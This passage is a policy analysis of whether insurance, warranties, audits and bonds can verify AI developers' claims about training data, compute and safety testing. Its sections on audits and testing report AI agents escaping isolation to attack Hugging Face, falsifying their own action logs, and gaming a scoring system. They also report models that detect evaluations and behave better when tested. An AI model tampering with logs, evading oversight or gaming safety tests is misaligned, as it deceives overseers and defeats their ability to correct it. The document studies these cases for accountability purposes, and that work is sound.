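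Hashes are most useful when the developer records them before training and gives them to someone else, because the developer then can't swap a doubtful dataset for a clean one when a buyer appears. But a hash doesn't show what is in the data. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Stanford investigation that found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers used to train image models. A developer could have recorded an accurate hash of LAION-5B without learning that the images were there.

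A buyer with access to the developer's storage can also use hashes to look for pirated books. Library Genesis (LibGen), one of the two pirate collections in the Anthropic case, identifies each file by its hash, so the buyer can hash all the developer's files and look for matches. This check takes little computation and produces almost no false alarms, but it fails if the developer converted the books to plain text or deleted the originals.

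Certificates let outsiders benefit from a check without seeing the records. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024, certifies generative AI models whose developers had permission to use their training data. It does not accept fair use as a substitute for permission, so a certificate avoids most of the legal uncertainty. However, the reviewers mainly judge applicants' written descriptions of their data and record-keeping, so a certificate is stronger evidence that a developer has a sensible process than that it disclosed all its training data.

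Many developers also publish a "model card", a short document about how they made a model and what it is for. Vandendriessche and colleagues call such cards "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence".

### Testing the finished model

A membership test tries to work out from a model whether a particular text was in its training data. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the probabilities tend to be higher for text it was trained on. The simplest test calculates the average loss over a text of n tokens,

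loss = −(1/n) × Σ log(probability of each token)

and treats the text as training data if the loss is below some threshold.

These tests work poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several on models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters whose training data was public. In most settings, the tests barely beat guessing. Developers typically train a model on a huge amount of text and use most of it only once or a few times, so each passage leaves little trace. Testing is also harder because a book outside the training data may share many phrases with one in it.

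Tests that use more computation do somewhat better. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it, to measure how much the text changed a model. Their test still picked the training text over one from outside the training data less than 70 per cent of the time in realistic settings. The largest models they tested had about a billion parameters, and few buyers would pay to train many versions of a larger one.

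A weak test is especially misleading when pirated books are rare. Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 books, of which 20 were in the training data. If the test flags 10 per cent of those 20 and 5 per cent of the other 980, it will flag two books correctly and 49 wrongly.

Testing many texts together can give stronger evidence than testing each one alone. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini and colleagues combined several membership tests across a collection of documents, and distinguished training collections from held-out ones with no false alarms in their experiments. A publisher could use this method to test whether a developer had trained on its catalogue. For comparison, the publisher would need similar texts that the developer certainly did not use, such as unpublished drafts. Otherwise, the test might detect only a difference in subject or date.

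Even a perfect membership test could not show whether a developer bought a book or pirated it, which was the issue behind Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A pirated copy of a novel has practically the same words as a purchased one, so the model would look the same either way. The settlement also covered books because Anthropic had downloaded them from LibGen or a second pirate library, and no test of a model can detect a book that the developer downloaded but never trained on.

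### Replaying the training run

A verifier can check how the developer trained the model rather than examine only the finished model. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals during training, and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some intervals at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer used undeclared data in that interval, the result should differ from the saved checkpoint.

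Replayed training will differ slightly from the developer's log even if the developer is honest, because different chips round numbers differently. The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest developer can try to keep a false log within it. Proof-of-learning, the 2021 method that introduced this kind of replay for neural networks, had this problem. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers constructed false logs that passed its check and took less computation to make than honest training.

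Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, added a test based on memory. A model temporarily does better on data it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data the developer says came immediately before it. The researchers tried this on small models, including a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) then built an attack that changes a model's answers to chosen questions while staying within a verifier's error tolerance. Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data each failed against the attack in at least one setting. It never succeeded against the paper's own method, which compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the model. That method also caught every attempt to skip data, reuse old updates or train at lower precision than promised.

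Four systems from 2026 show progress in verifying where training data came from. One of them, AIBoMGen, is a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. It records hashes of the dataset and the model as the job runs and signs the result, without replaying anything.

| System | Models tested | Reported cost | What the check takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG | Up to 4 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them in training | 14.3% more computation | The declared dataset and starting model |
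| AFTUNE | Open-source language models of several sizes | "Modest" | The client's own dataset and a trusted starting model |
| SciCheck | 100,000 to 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | The plan the developer posted before training |
| AIBoMGen | Classification and regression models for tables and images | "Negligible" | An honest platform operator |

If OVIG's percentage held for the 400-billion-parameter model in the previous section, the checks would add about $12 million to an $86 million run. That $12 million is hundreds of times a warranty insurer's whole underwriting fee. SciCheck would cost more than the run, mostly because the verifier trains its own model for comparison. Replaying a few segments took under 1.5 seconds, but on models about a million times smaller.

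Replay also requires the developer to disclose a lot. Su and colleagues say that OVIG does not keep the data private during a dispute. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AFTUNE, which repeats small blocks of the training inside secure hardware at the provider's site, so the client learns whether a block was correct without seeing the model. They chose this approach because cryptographic proofs are still far too slow. One such system took up to 15 extra minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had produced a single token correctly.

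OVIG has a financial side that resembles an escrow. The company doing the training puts down a deposit and forfeits it if a check fails. Su and colleagues calculate that cheating does not pay if the forfeited amount L satisfies

L > (S + (1 − p) × V) / (p − f) − R

where S is the cost saved by cheating, V any other gain from it, p the chance of detection, f the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work and R the fee for the job. Suppose the fee is $1 million, cheating saves $500,000 and brings another $2 million, and f is 0.5 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, a deposit of about $130,000 is enough. With a 20 per cent chance, it has to be $9.8 million. Sellers in insured deals typically leave half a per cent of the price in escrow, which would be far too little for a statement that is hard to check.

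### How small a pirate library is

Random checks can easily miss a little forbidden data, though they are good at catching a developer that faked much of its training. If a tenth of the segments are false, 30 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, by the formula for sampling customers' requests. But 10,000 books of 100,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, out of the 26 trillion used to train the model in the previous section. In a run with millions of short segments, about one in 26,000 would contain text from the books, so the verifier would need roughly 78,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

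So many checks would also wrongly flag some honest developers' work. In some of Su and colleagues' tests, OVIG rejected up to 0.1 per cent of honest intervals, which would mean about 78 false alarms. The verifier could repeat the failed checks on other chips, but that would take more time and money. A developer might also spread the books thinly across the run, so that no segment differed enough to cross the threshold.

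Even more simply, the developer could put the pirated books in the declared dataset under a misleading name. Replay would then correctly confirm that the developer had trained on the declared data.

Replay would be valuable to a buyer mainly because it can show that a particular set of files produced the model. The buyer can then search those files for the text of known books, and a text search makes far fewer mistakes than a membership test.

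### Data with a clean record

A text search finds only text the verifier can recognise. Suppose a developer trains one model on pirated books, asks it to write a million new stories and essays, and trains a second model on those. The second model has learned from the pirated books indirectly, but its dataset contains no pirated text, its logs are accurate, its hashes match, and every replayed segment passes.

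To rule this out, the verifier would also have to examine the model that wrote the synthetic data and any model that had supplied data for that one. If an outside company owns one of those models, that company may refuse access. Compute accounting could help find an undeclared model, since training it and generating the text would both use chip-hours, but a small model might use so few that they fit easily within the chip-hours the accounting can't explain.

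The starting model causes a similar problem. OVIG and AFTUNE both check fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further. AFTUNE treats the hash of the original model as trusted. If the original developer trained that model on pirated books, a flawless replay of the fine-tuning would not reveal it. A complete check would have to start from the random numbers that the first training run began with.

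These systems were also designed for a different kind of distrust. In AFTUNE, the client chooses the dataset and worries that the cloud provider will not use it properly, whereas an outsider who doubts a developer's data is worried about a dataset the developer chose. SciCheck is closer to the outsider's situation, since the person who trains the model also writes the plan. But Nguyen and colleagues say that it does not verify how that person arrived at the plan, so it would not detect an earlier model or an abandoned experiment.

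Laundering the data may not protect the developer from a lawsuit. If the developer downloaded the books illegally, the copyright owners can still sue over the downloads, and may be able to prove them with files from an old laptop or testimony from a former employee. The law is also unsettled on whether the second model itself infringes copyright.

### What an insurer could honestly cover

An insurer should sell this cover only if it has some basis for estimating how often such statements are false and how much a false one would cost. The Anthropic settlement gives it a first benchmark for the cost, about $3,000 a book, but how well it can estimate the rest depends on the wording.

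| Statement | Could an insurer cover it? | What it should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| We held licences for the works on this list | Yes | The licences, and confirmation from a sample of licensors |
| We downloaded nothing from these pirate libraries | Yes, up to a modest limit | A search of the company's storage, collection logs and separate interviews with engineers |
| Our training infringed no copyright | Only as a bet on the courts | A legal opinion, and a cap on the insurer's total across all developers |
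| No other data contributed to the model | No | Replay of the whole run and of every earlier model behind it |

The statement about pirate libraries is probably the most useful one to insure. It is a negative claim, but it names particular sources, so the insurer knows what to look for. It also covers books that the developer downloaded but never used, which tests of the model would miss. A search could cost far more than a normal underwriting fee, but $250,000 of work would be reasonable on a policy that might pay $50 million.

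Insurers are mostly adding exclusions for copyright or for AI as a whole. This is sensible when the developer makes the broad claim that training infringed no copyright. But when the claim is only about where the data came from, an insurer that excludes the risk without investigating loses the chance to learn whether the developer has anything to hide.

The seller should also keep a real share of the risk. An escrow of $25 million on the $500 million sale would cover about 8,300 books at the settlement's rate. The insurer should refuse a warranty limited to what the founders know, since neither the escrow nor the policy would have to pay if the founders had never asked where the data came from.

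## Could they assure that safety tests were done properly, as an audit would?

A claim about safety tests usually mixes fact with judgement and prediction, whereas whether a developer downloaded books from a pirate library is a question of fact. Suppose the seller of the $500 million developer states that it tested whether its model could help with biological weapons and that the model is safe to release. The seller is claiming that it ran the tests, that it reported all the results, that the tests were good, and that the model is safe. A warranty can cover some of these claims much better than others.

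### Four claims in one

| Claim | Could a warranty cover it? | What would show it was false |
|---|---|---|
| We ran these tests on this model, with these results | Yes | Missing logs, or very different results when someone repeats the tests |
| We reported every result | Yes, if the contract defines a test | One worse result that the seller left out |
| The tests were good | Only as a promise that the seller followed a named method | A departure from the method |
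| The model is safe | No, because this is a forecast | Harm, perhaps years later |

The buyer can check that the tests took place by reading the logs and repeating a sample on the same version of the model. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the buyer has to allow for chance. If the developer accurately reported harmful answers to 10 per cent of 300 questions, a repeat would normally come out within about 5 percentage points of that. A result of 13 per cent could therefore be due to chance, but 20 per cent would need an explanation.

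Selective reporting is harder to catch. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release and has only a 20 per cent chance of passing a rather noisy test. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The developer can then truthfully report that the model passed. If it also represented that it had reported every result, that statement would cover the nine other runs. As with the harassment complaints in Griffith's example, the developer, as seller, would have to search its records and list the bad results as exceptions, or be in breach.

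The difficulty is defining what counts as a test. Engineers try out models informally all day, so a seller who promised to disclose every trial would almost certainly break the promise. If the contract covers only formal evaluations, a developer can avoid disclosing a failed one by calling it an experiment.

A contract can do little to ensure that the tests were good. It can have the developer state, for instance, that biologists spent 200 hours questioning the model with its safety filters off, but that statement can be true even if the method was poor. It is also easy to make mistakes in tests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of hacking ability that somebody had accidentally set up so that no model could solve it. A developer could honestly but wrongly report its model's failure on such a test as reassuring.

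Whether a model is safe depends on what users will ask it and what tools they will connect it to, so a statement that it is safe is partly a forecast. Representations cover facts at signing or closing, and warranty policies normally exclude forecasts. The seller could instead state a fact, such as that it knows of no user who got working instructions for a weapon, but that mainly describes what the seller knows.

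An insurer also cannot easily measure safety as an error rate, the way insurers of AI performance measure misread invoices. If a model gives no dangerous answers in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be one in 1,000. A model that received a million dangerous requests a year could then fail 1,000 times, even if the requests closely resembled the tests.

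A warranty insurer would lose some money if the factual claims were false. If the buyer of the $500 million developer had to withdraw the model for three months to redo tests the seller had faked, the buyer might lose $12.5 million of the developer's $50 million annual earnings. The insurer would pay $10 million of that after the retention.

### The four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety claims. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust.

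| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What could escape it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, some documents and interviews | We found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
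| 2 | Months. Some access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, compute records, staff in several departments | We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its release rules | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years. Full access to models, training data and decisions | There was no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
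| 4 | Continuous. Hardware attestation, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues said that the best current audits reached level 1. They thought auditors could reach level 2 by the middle of the year with some investment, and recommended it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but guessed that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious spending began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain from more auditing, but they openly acknowledge how little level 1 can detect.

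A level 1 auditor mostly runs its own tests on the model. These give some evidence about whether the model is dangerous, but little about whether the developer fully reported the tests it ran, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, the auditor can start checking for cherry-picked results by reading samples of the logs, but it could still miss a worse result in the records it didn't sample.

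An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may run several versions of a model, including some for staff only that have fewer restrictions than the public product. It may also relax a filter or connect a new tool the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. A warranty policy lasts three years or more, but it covers what was true at the time of the sale, so a later change to the model would not normally breach a warranty.

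In the $500 million purchase, a level 1 audit would cost a warranty insurer 18 to 35 per cent of its $1.7 million premium, whereas the ordinary underwriting fee is $25,000 to $50,000. The same audit would cost the buyer only about a tenth of a per cent of the purchase price. Time is probably a bigger obstacle than cost, since a level 2 audit takes months and insurers often finish their review over a weekend. An insurer could realistically rely only on an audit that the developer had already undergone.

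### What evaluators have been allowed to see

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read the answers. Brundage and colleagues found that developers chose whether to take part, set the terms in private contracts, and rarely invited evaluators back after updating a system. A few government institutes had seen more, including models' reasoning and some internal documents.

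METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published several summaries of what Anthropic gave it before a release. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic gave it access to the model and a small amount of company information. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do, because too few of its tasks were hard enough.

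For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic gave the evaluators ten business days with the model and let them read its reasoning. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An outsider who receives scores from a company still doesn't know whether it left any out.

The arrangements for Mythos 5.2 were similar, but access was improving. In October the evaluators also completed a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using what METR (2026) describes as much more internal information. METR took no payment for the September and November evaluations. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final text.

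### An investigation inside OpenAI

The fullest public example of outside access began with a test in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the exercises were scored.

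METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation that OpenAI allowed outsiders to conduct. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

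OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would help. They also left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to look for root causes too, which could take weeks or months.

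The investigators made the most progress in checking whether the records were complete. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 agent records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI eventually added a set of 1,196 chosen by a much simpler rule. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had records for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

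A buyer could use the same method to check that a developer had handed over all its test results, by comparing them with another record of the tests, such as the job logs. OpenAI supplied both sets of data in this case, so the method can't rule out deception, but a company that wanted to hide something would have to falsify both consistently.

Some of the records were false even though nobody at OpenAI had altered them. The agents had worked out how to make the records show a different command from the one they had run, and the investigators found such fakes in at least 96 records. The fakes they found were small and obvious trials. Still, a company could warrant in good faith that its test logs were accurate and be wrong because the model under test had tampered with them.

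The three investigators also could not read all 1,300 records themselves, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the attackers had been running the same model. The investigators caught their agents making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

The case also shows how a developer can honestly report a test score that means very little. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents discovered that they could skip the hacking and calculate the secret codes used as proof of success. They held back from doing so because they expected a check on their methods, but METR understands that OpenAI had not set one up.

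OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. It also limited the report to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The report is much better evidence than a company's own press release. But METR did not see OpenAI's account of the incident before publication, and checking that account was outside its task, so even in this unusually open case METR was not auditing the company's claims.

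### Who should pay the auditor?

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more agreeable one next time. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed accounting frauds, as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. At level 3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

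METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also depends on developers for access, which they can refuse. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Changing who pays would not remove that pressure as long as access is voluntary.

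The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system.

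Under the new system, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was badly corrupted. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives and not from better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

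Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to the source of the money. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much, and they were possible because an engineer can go back to a chimney with the same instrument. Someone can similarly repeat a safety test on a saved model, but repeating the test won't reveal a result that the developer never mentioned.

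It might be better for an insurer to pay the auditor than for the developer to do so. If the insurer has to pay when a safety report is false, it gains nothing from an auditor who overlooks the falsehood. It might even prefer an auditor who finds too many problems, since each one is a reason to exclude something from coverage.

But an insurer would want the auditor to examine only the losses it covers, which don't include harm to the public. The insurer could also lose business to a rival with a less strict auditor, as in cyber insurance.

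The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, which is probably why the plants polluted less. A warranty insurer's auditor would report privately to the insurer, which could exclude the problem from coverage and tell no one else. Paying auditors through a warranty insurer would copy one part of the Gujarat reform but leave out the random assignment, the repeat measurements and the regulator.

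### Honest tests that mislead

A developer can run good tests, report them all, and still give a false picture if the model behaves differently when tested. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In trials described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

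With some invented numbers, suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it treats as tests and in 10 per cent of all others. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of the developer's trials, the developer will measure a rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

If the model treats only 5 per cent of real conversations as likely tests, the rate in use will be about 9.6 per cent, seven times as high. The developer's report would be accurate and complete, so the seller would have breached no representation and the insurer would owe nothing.

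A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, a reading of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

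In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a single task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

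In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose moved its results substantially one way, and telling it a wrong purpose moved them the other way.

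An insurer therefore can't correct the reported failure rate by adding a fixed margin, since it doesn't know whether the rate is too high or too low. A bad result probably still deserves more attention than a good one. In July 2026 Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of AISI's tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

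An auditor who can only query the model has the same difficulty as the developer, because the model may recognise the auditor's tests too. Deeper access helps. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because they had records of real use, which an outsider would need the developer's permission to see, and Anthropic's figure required access to the model's internals. But AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) think monitoring may be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

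### Lawsuits over the word "safe"

A warranty can't cover a general claim that a model is safe, but a developer may still have to defend one in court. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

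California separately sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The case is about what OpenAI did, so careful wording in a safety report would be little defence.

Suits like these can deter developers in a way that warranty insurance does not, because the developer is the defendant and the states can act for people who never signed a contract with it. But the suits come after the harm, and the courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI's statements were false. If the states win, other developers will have a stronger reason to test before they call a product safe. They could also protect themselves more easily by making vaguer claims, except where a law such as SB 53 requires them to publish their results.

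## What would a market that gives credible assurance need?

An insurance market could give outsiders good reason to believe a developer's claim about training only if it met several conditions. Someone must lose money if the claim is false, and a falsehood must have a fair chance of being discovered. The developer must face a penalty that it can't pass on to an insurer. The contract must define a payout event that someone can show has occurred, and there must be enough capital to cover the payout. The insurer also needs access to the evidence and the expertise to judge it.

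Insurers rarely have that access or expertise today. The other conditions vary from claim to claim.

| Condition | Compute total | Data provenance | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone loses money | Only in special cases | Yes, copyright owners and the buyer | Mostly the public |
| Fair chance of discovery | Poor if the total is too low | Moderate, through lawsuits and leaks | Good for faked tests, poor for omitted ones |
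| Uninsured penalty | Mainly fines | Yes, when a settlement exceeds the cover | Mainly lawsuits by states |
| Payout event | Yes, with agreed counting rules | Yes, for named sources | Yes, for named tests |
| Enough capital | Yes | Up to a modest limit | Not for a catastrophe |

According to Trout's summary, insurers want many independent risks, accidental losses with a definite time, place, cause and amount, a chance of loss they can calculate, and an affordable premium. A developer's lie is deliberate, so nobody should insure the developer against the penalty for it. Warranty insurance can exist because the same lie is an accident from the point of view of someone buying the company.

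Trout also points out that insurers do badly with losses that emerge many years later. They can't adjust the premium to the customer's behaviour in time, and underwriters may charge too little today and leave the losses to their successors. An undeclared training run could easily go undiscovered for that long.

### A bond on a compute total

The biggest gap for compute totals is that often nobody loses money when the declared figure is too low. A bond would fill this gap because the developer would deposit money with a neutral party and forfeit it if a stated fact proved false, even if the falsehood harmed no one.

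Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train, and so avoids the EU's systemic-risk duties. Over three years it saves $6 million in compliance costs and makes another $14 million by launching earlier, for a total gain G of $20 million. To deter this, the bond, like a fine, must exceed G / p, where p is the chance of discovery.

The table assumes that locking up money costs the developer 6 per cent a year. It also assumes that the chance of discovery is 10 per cent without attestation and 80 per cent with it.

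| Chance of discovery | Smallest bond that deters | Cost of locking it up for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400m | $72m |
| 10% (no attestation) | $200m | $36m |
| 20% | $100m | $18m |
| 50% | $40m | $7.2m |
| 80% (attestation) | $25m | $4.5m |

Attestation shrinks the bond to an eighth of its former size. This matters most to honest developers, who get the deposit back but still pay to lock it up. Suppose a regulator let any developer that declares less than 10²⁵ FLOP choose between posting the bond and taking on the systemic-risk duties anyway, at a cost of $20 million. Without attestation, the bond would cost an honest developer $36 million, so it would choose the duties and nobody would post a bond. On these assumptions, the bond is cheaper than the duties only if the chance of discovering a lie is above 18 per cent. A larger gain from lying would not change that threshold, as long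 as the duties cost an honest developer as much as a liar saves by avoiding them.

With attestation, the honest developer's cost falls from $20 million to $4.5 million, so it should be willing to pay up to $15.5 million for attestation. The computing overhead may be small. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a figure of under 5 per cent from a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which would add about half a million dollars to an $11 million training run. The pilot's larger expense was the human work on legal agreements and code review. But the pilot ran on a single GPU, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. A developer shouldn't control the verifier when the result determines whether it forfeits $25 million.

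The 80 per cent figure also assumes that the attestation covers all the developer's chips, not just those used for the declared run.

The contract has to allow for honest error, since the European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. It could require the developer to forfeit the bond only if the true total is more than 30 per cent above the declared one. The developer in the example would still exceed that threshold, since its true total was 50 per cent above. If an honest developer wrongly fails the check 1 per cent of the time, the smallest bond rises slightly to G / (p − 0.01), or about $25.3 million with attestation and $222 million without.

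The money at risk must remain the developer's own. A surety company could post the bond for a fee, but it should be able to recover the full payout from the developer, as sureties normally can. Someone also needs a reason to look for false claims. If a tenth of the $25 million went to whoever proved the claim false, an engineer who knew about a hidden training run could earn $2.5 million by reporting it.

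A large fine could have much the same effect as a bond. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would fine developers up to $1 million per violation for knowingly making false statements in the reports they publish with new models. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a false report that stayed online for 25 days could cost as much as the smaller bond. But the ban covers only subjects that the report must include, such as the developer's risk assessments and their results, and those subjects don't include its training compute or data sources. The government would have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false, whereas a bond would also punish founders who had avoided finding out. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it was still there in September.

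### Cover that depends on evidence

An insurer could refuse to cover a developer without attestation or a completed audit. This would solve some of the insurer's problems with time and cost, because the developer could pay for one long audit and show the results to every insurer. The start-up AIUC already does something similar for AI agents. It bases its prices on tests that try to break a system thousands of times, according to VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*.

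The insurer would ask for strong evidence only about facts that affect what it might pay. The way it sets premiums could give it a reason to check claims about training. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor, suggests basing liability premiums partly on training compute. Weil compares this with workplace injury insurance, where the insurer sets the premium from an employer's estimated payroll and corrects it at the end of the year.

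Suppose the insurer charged $10 million for every 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer that used 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would owe $62 million, and if it declared only half its compute, it would underpay by $31 million. The insurer would then have a direct reason to check the total, even if the false figure harmed nobody else. The developer would also have a new reason to lie, so this pricing would work only if the insurer could inspect the records or the hardware.

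Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold insurers liable for false ones. Regulators and customers could then see the kind of conclusions that warranty insurers keep private.

A developer that dislikes these conditions can go without insurance unless the law or its customers require it. Weil therefore proposes compulsory liability insurance.

### An insurer owned by the developers

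*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. All three authors have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout works for AIUC, and The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) names Kvist and Dattani as two of AIUC's three founders. Kvist previously worked at Anthropic, and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR.

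Members of a mutual, in which AI developers insure each other, would have both a reason to catch false safety reports and the expertise to do it. If one member hid a bad test result, its rivals would share the cost of any disaster that followed, and their engineers would know what to look for in its logs. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do with their own institutions. But members would also share an interest in keeping embarrassing findings quiet, so outsiders would learn little unless the mutual had to publish something.

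In the 2025 article, Trout expects developers to need pressure to buy insurance and recommends a law that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not satisfy the law through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

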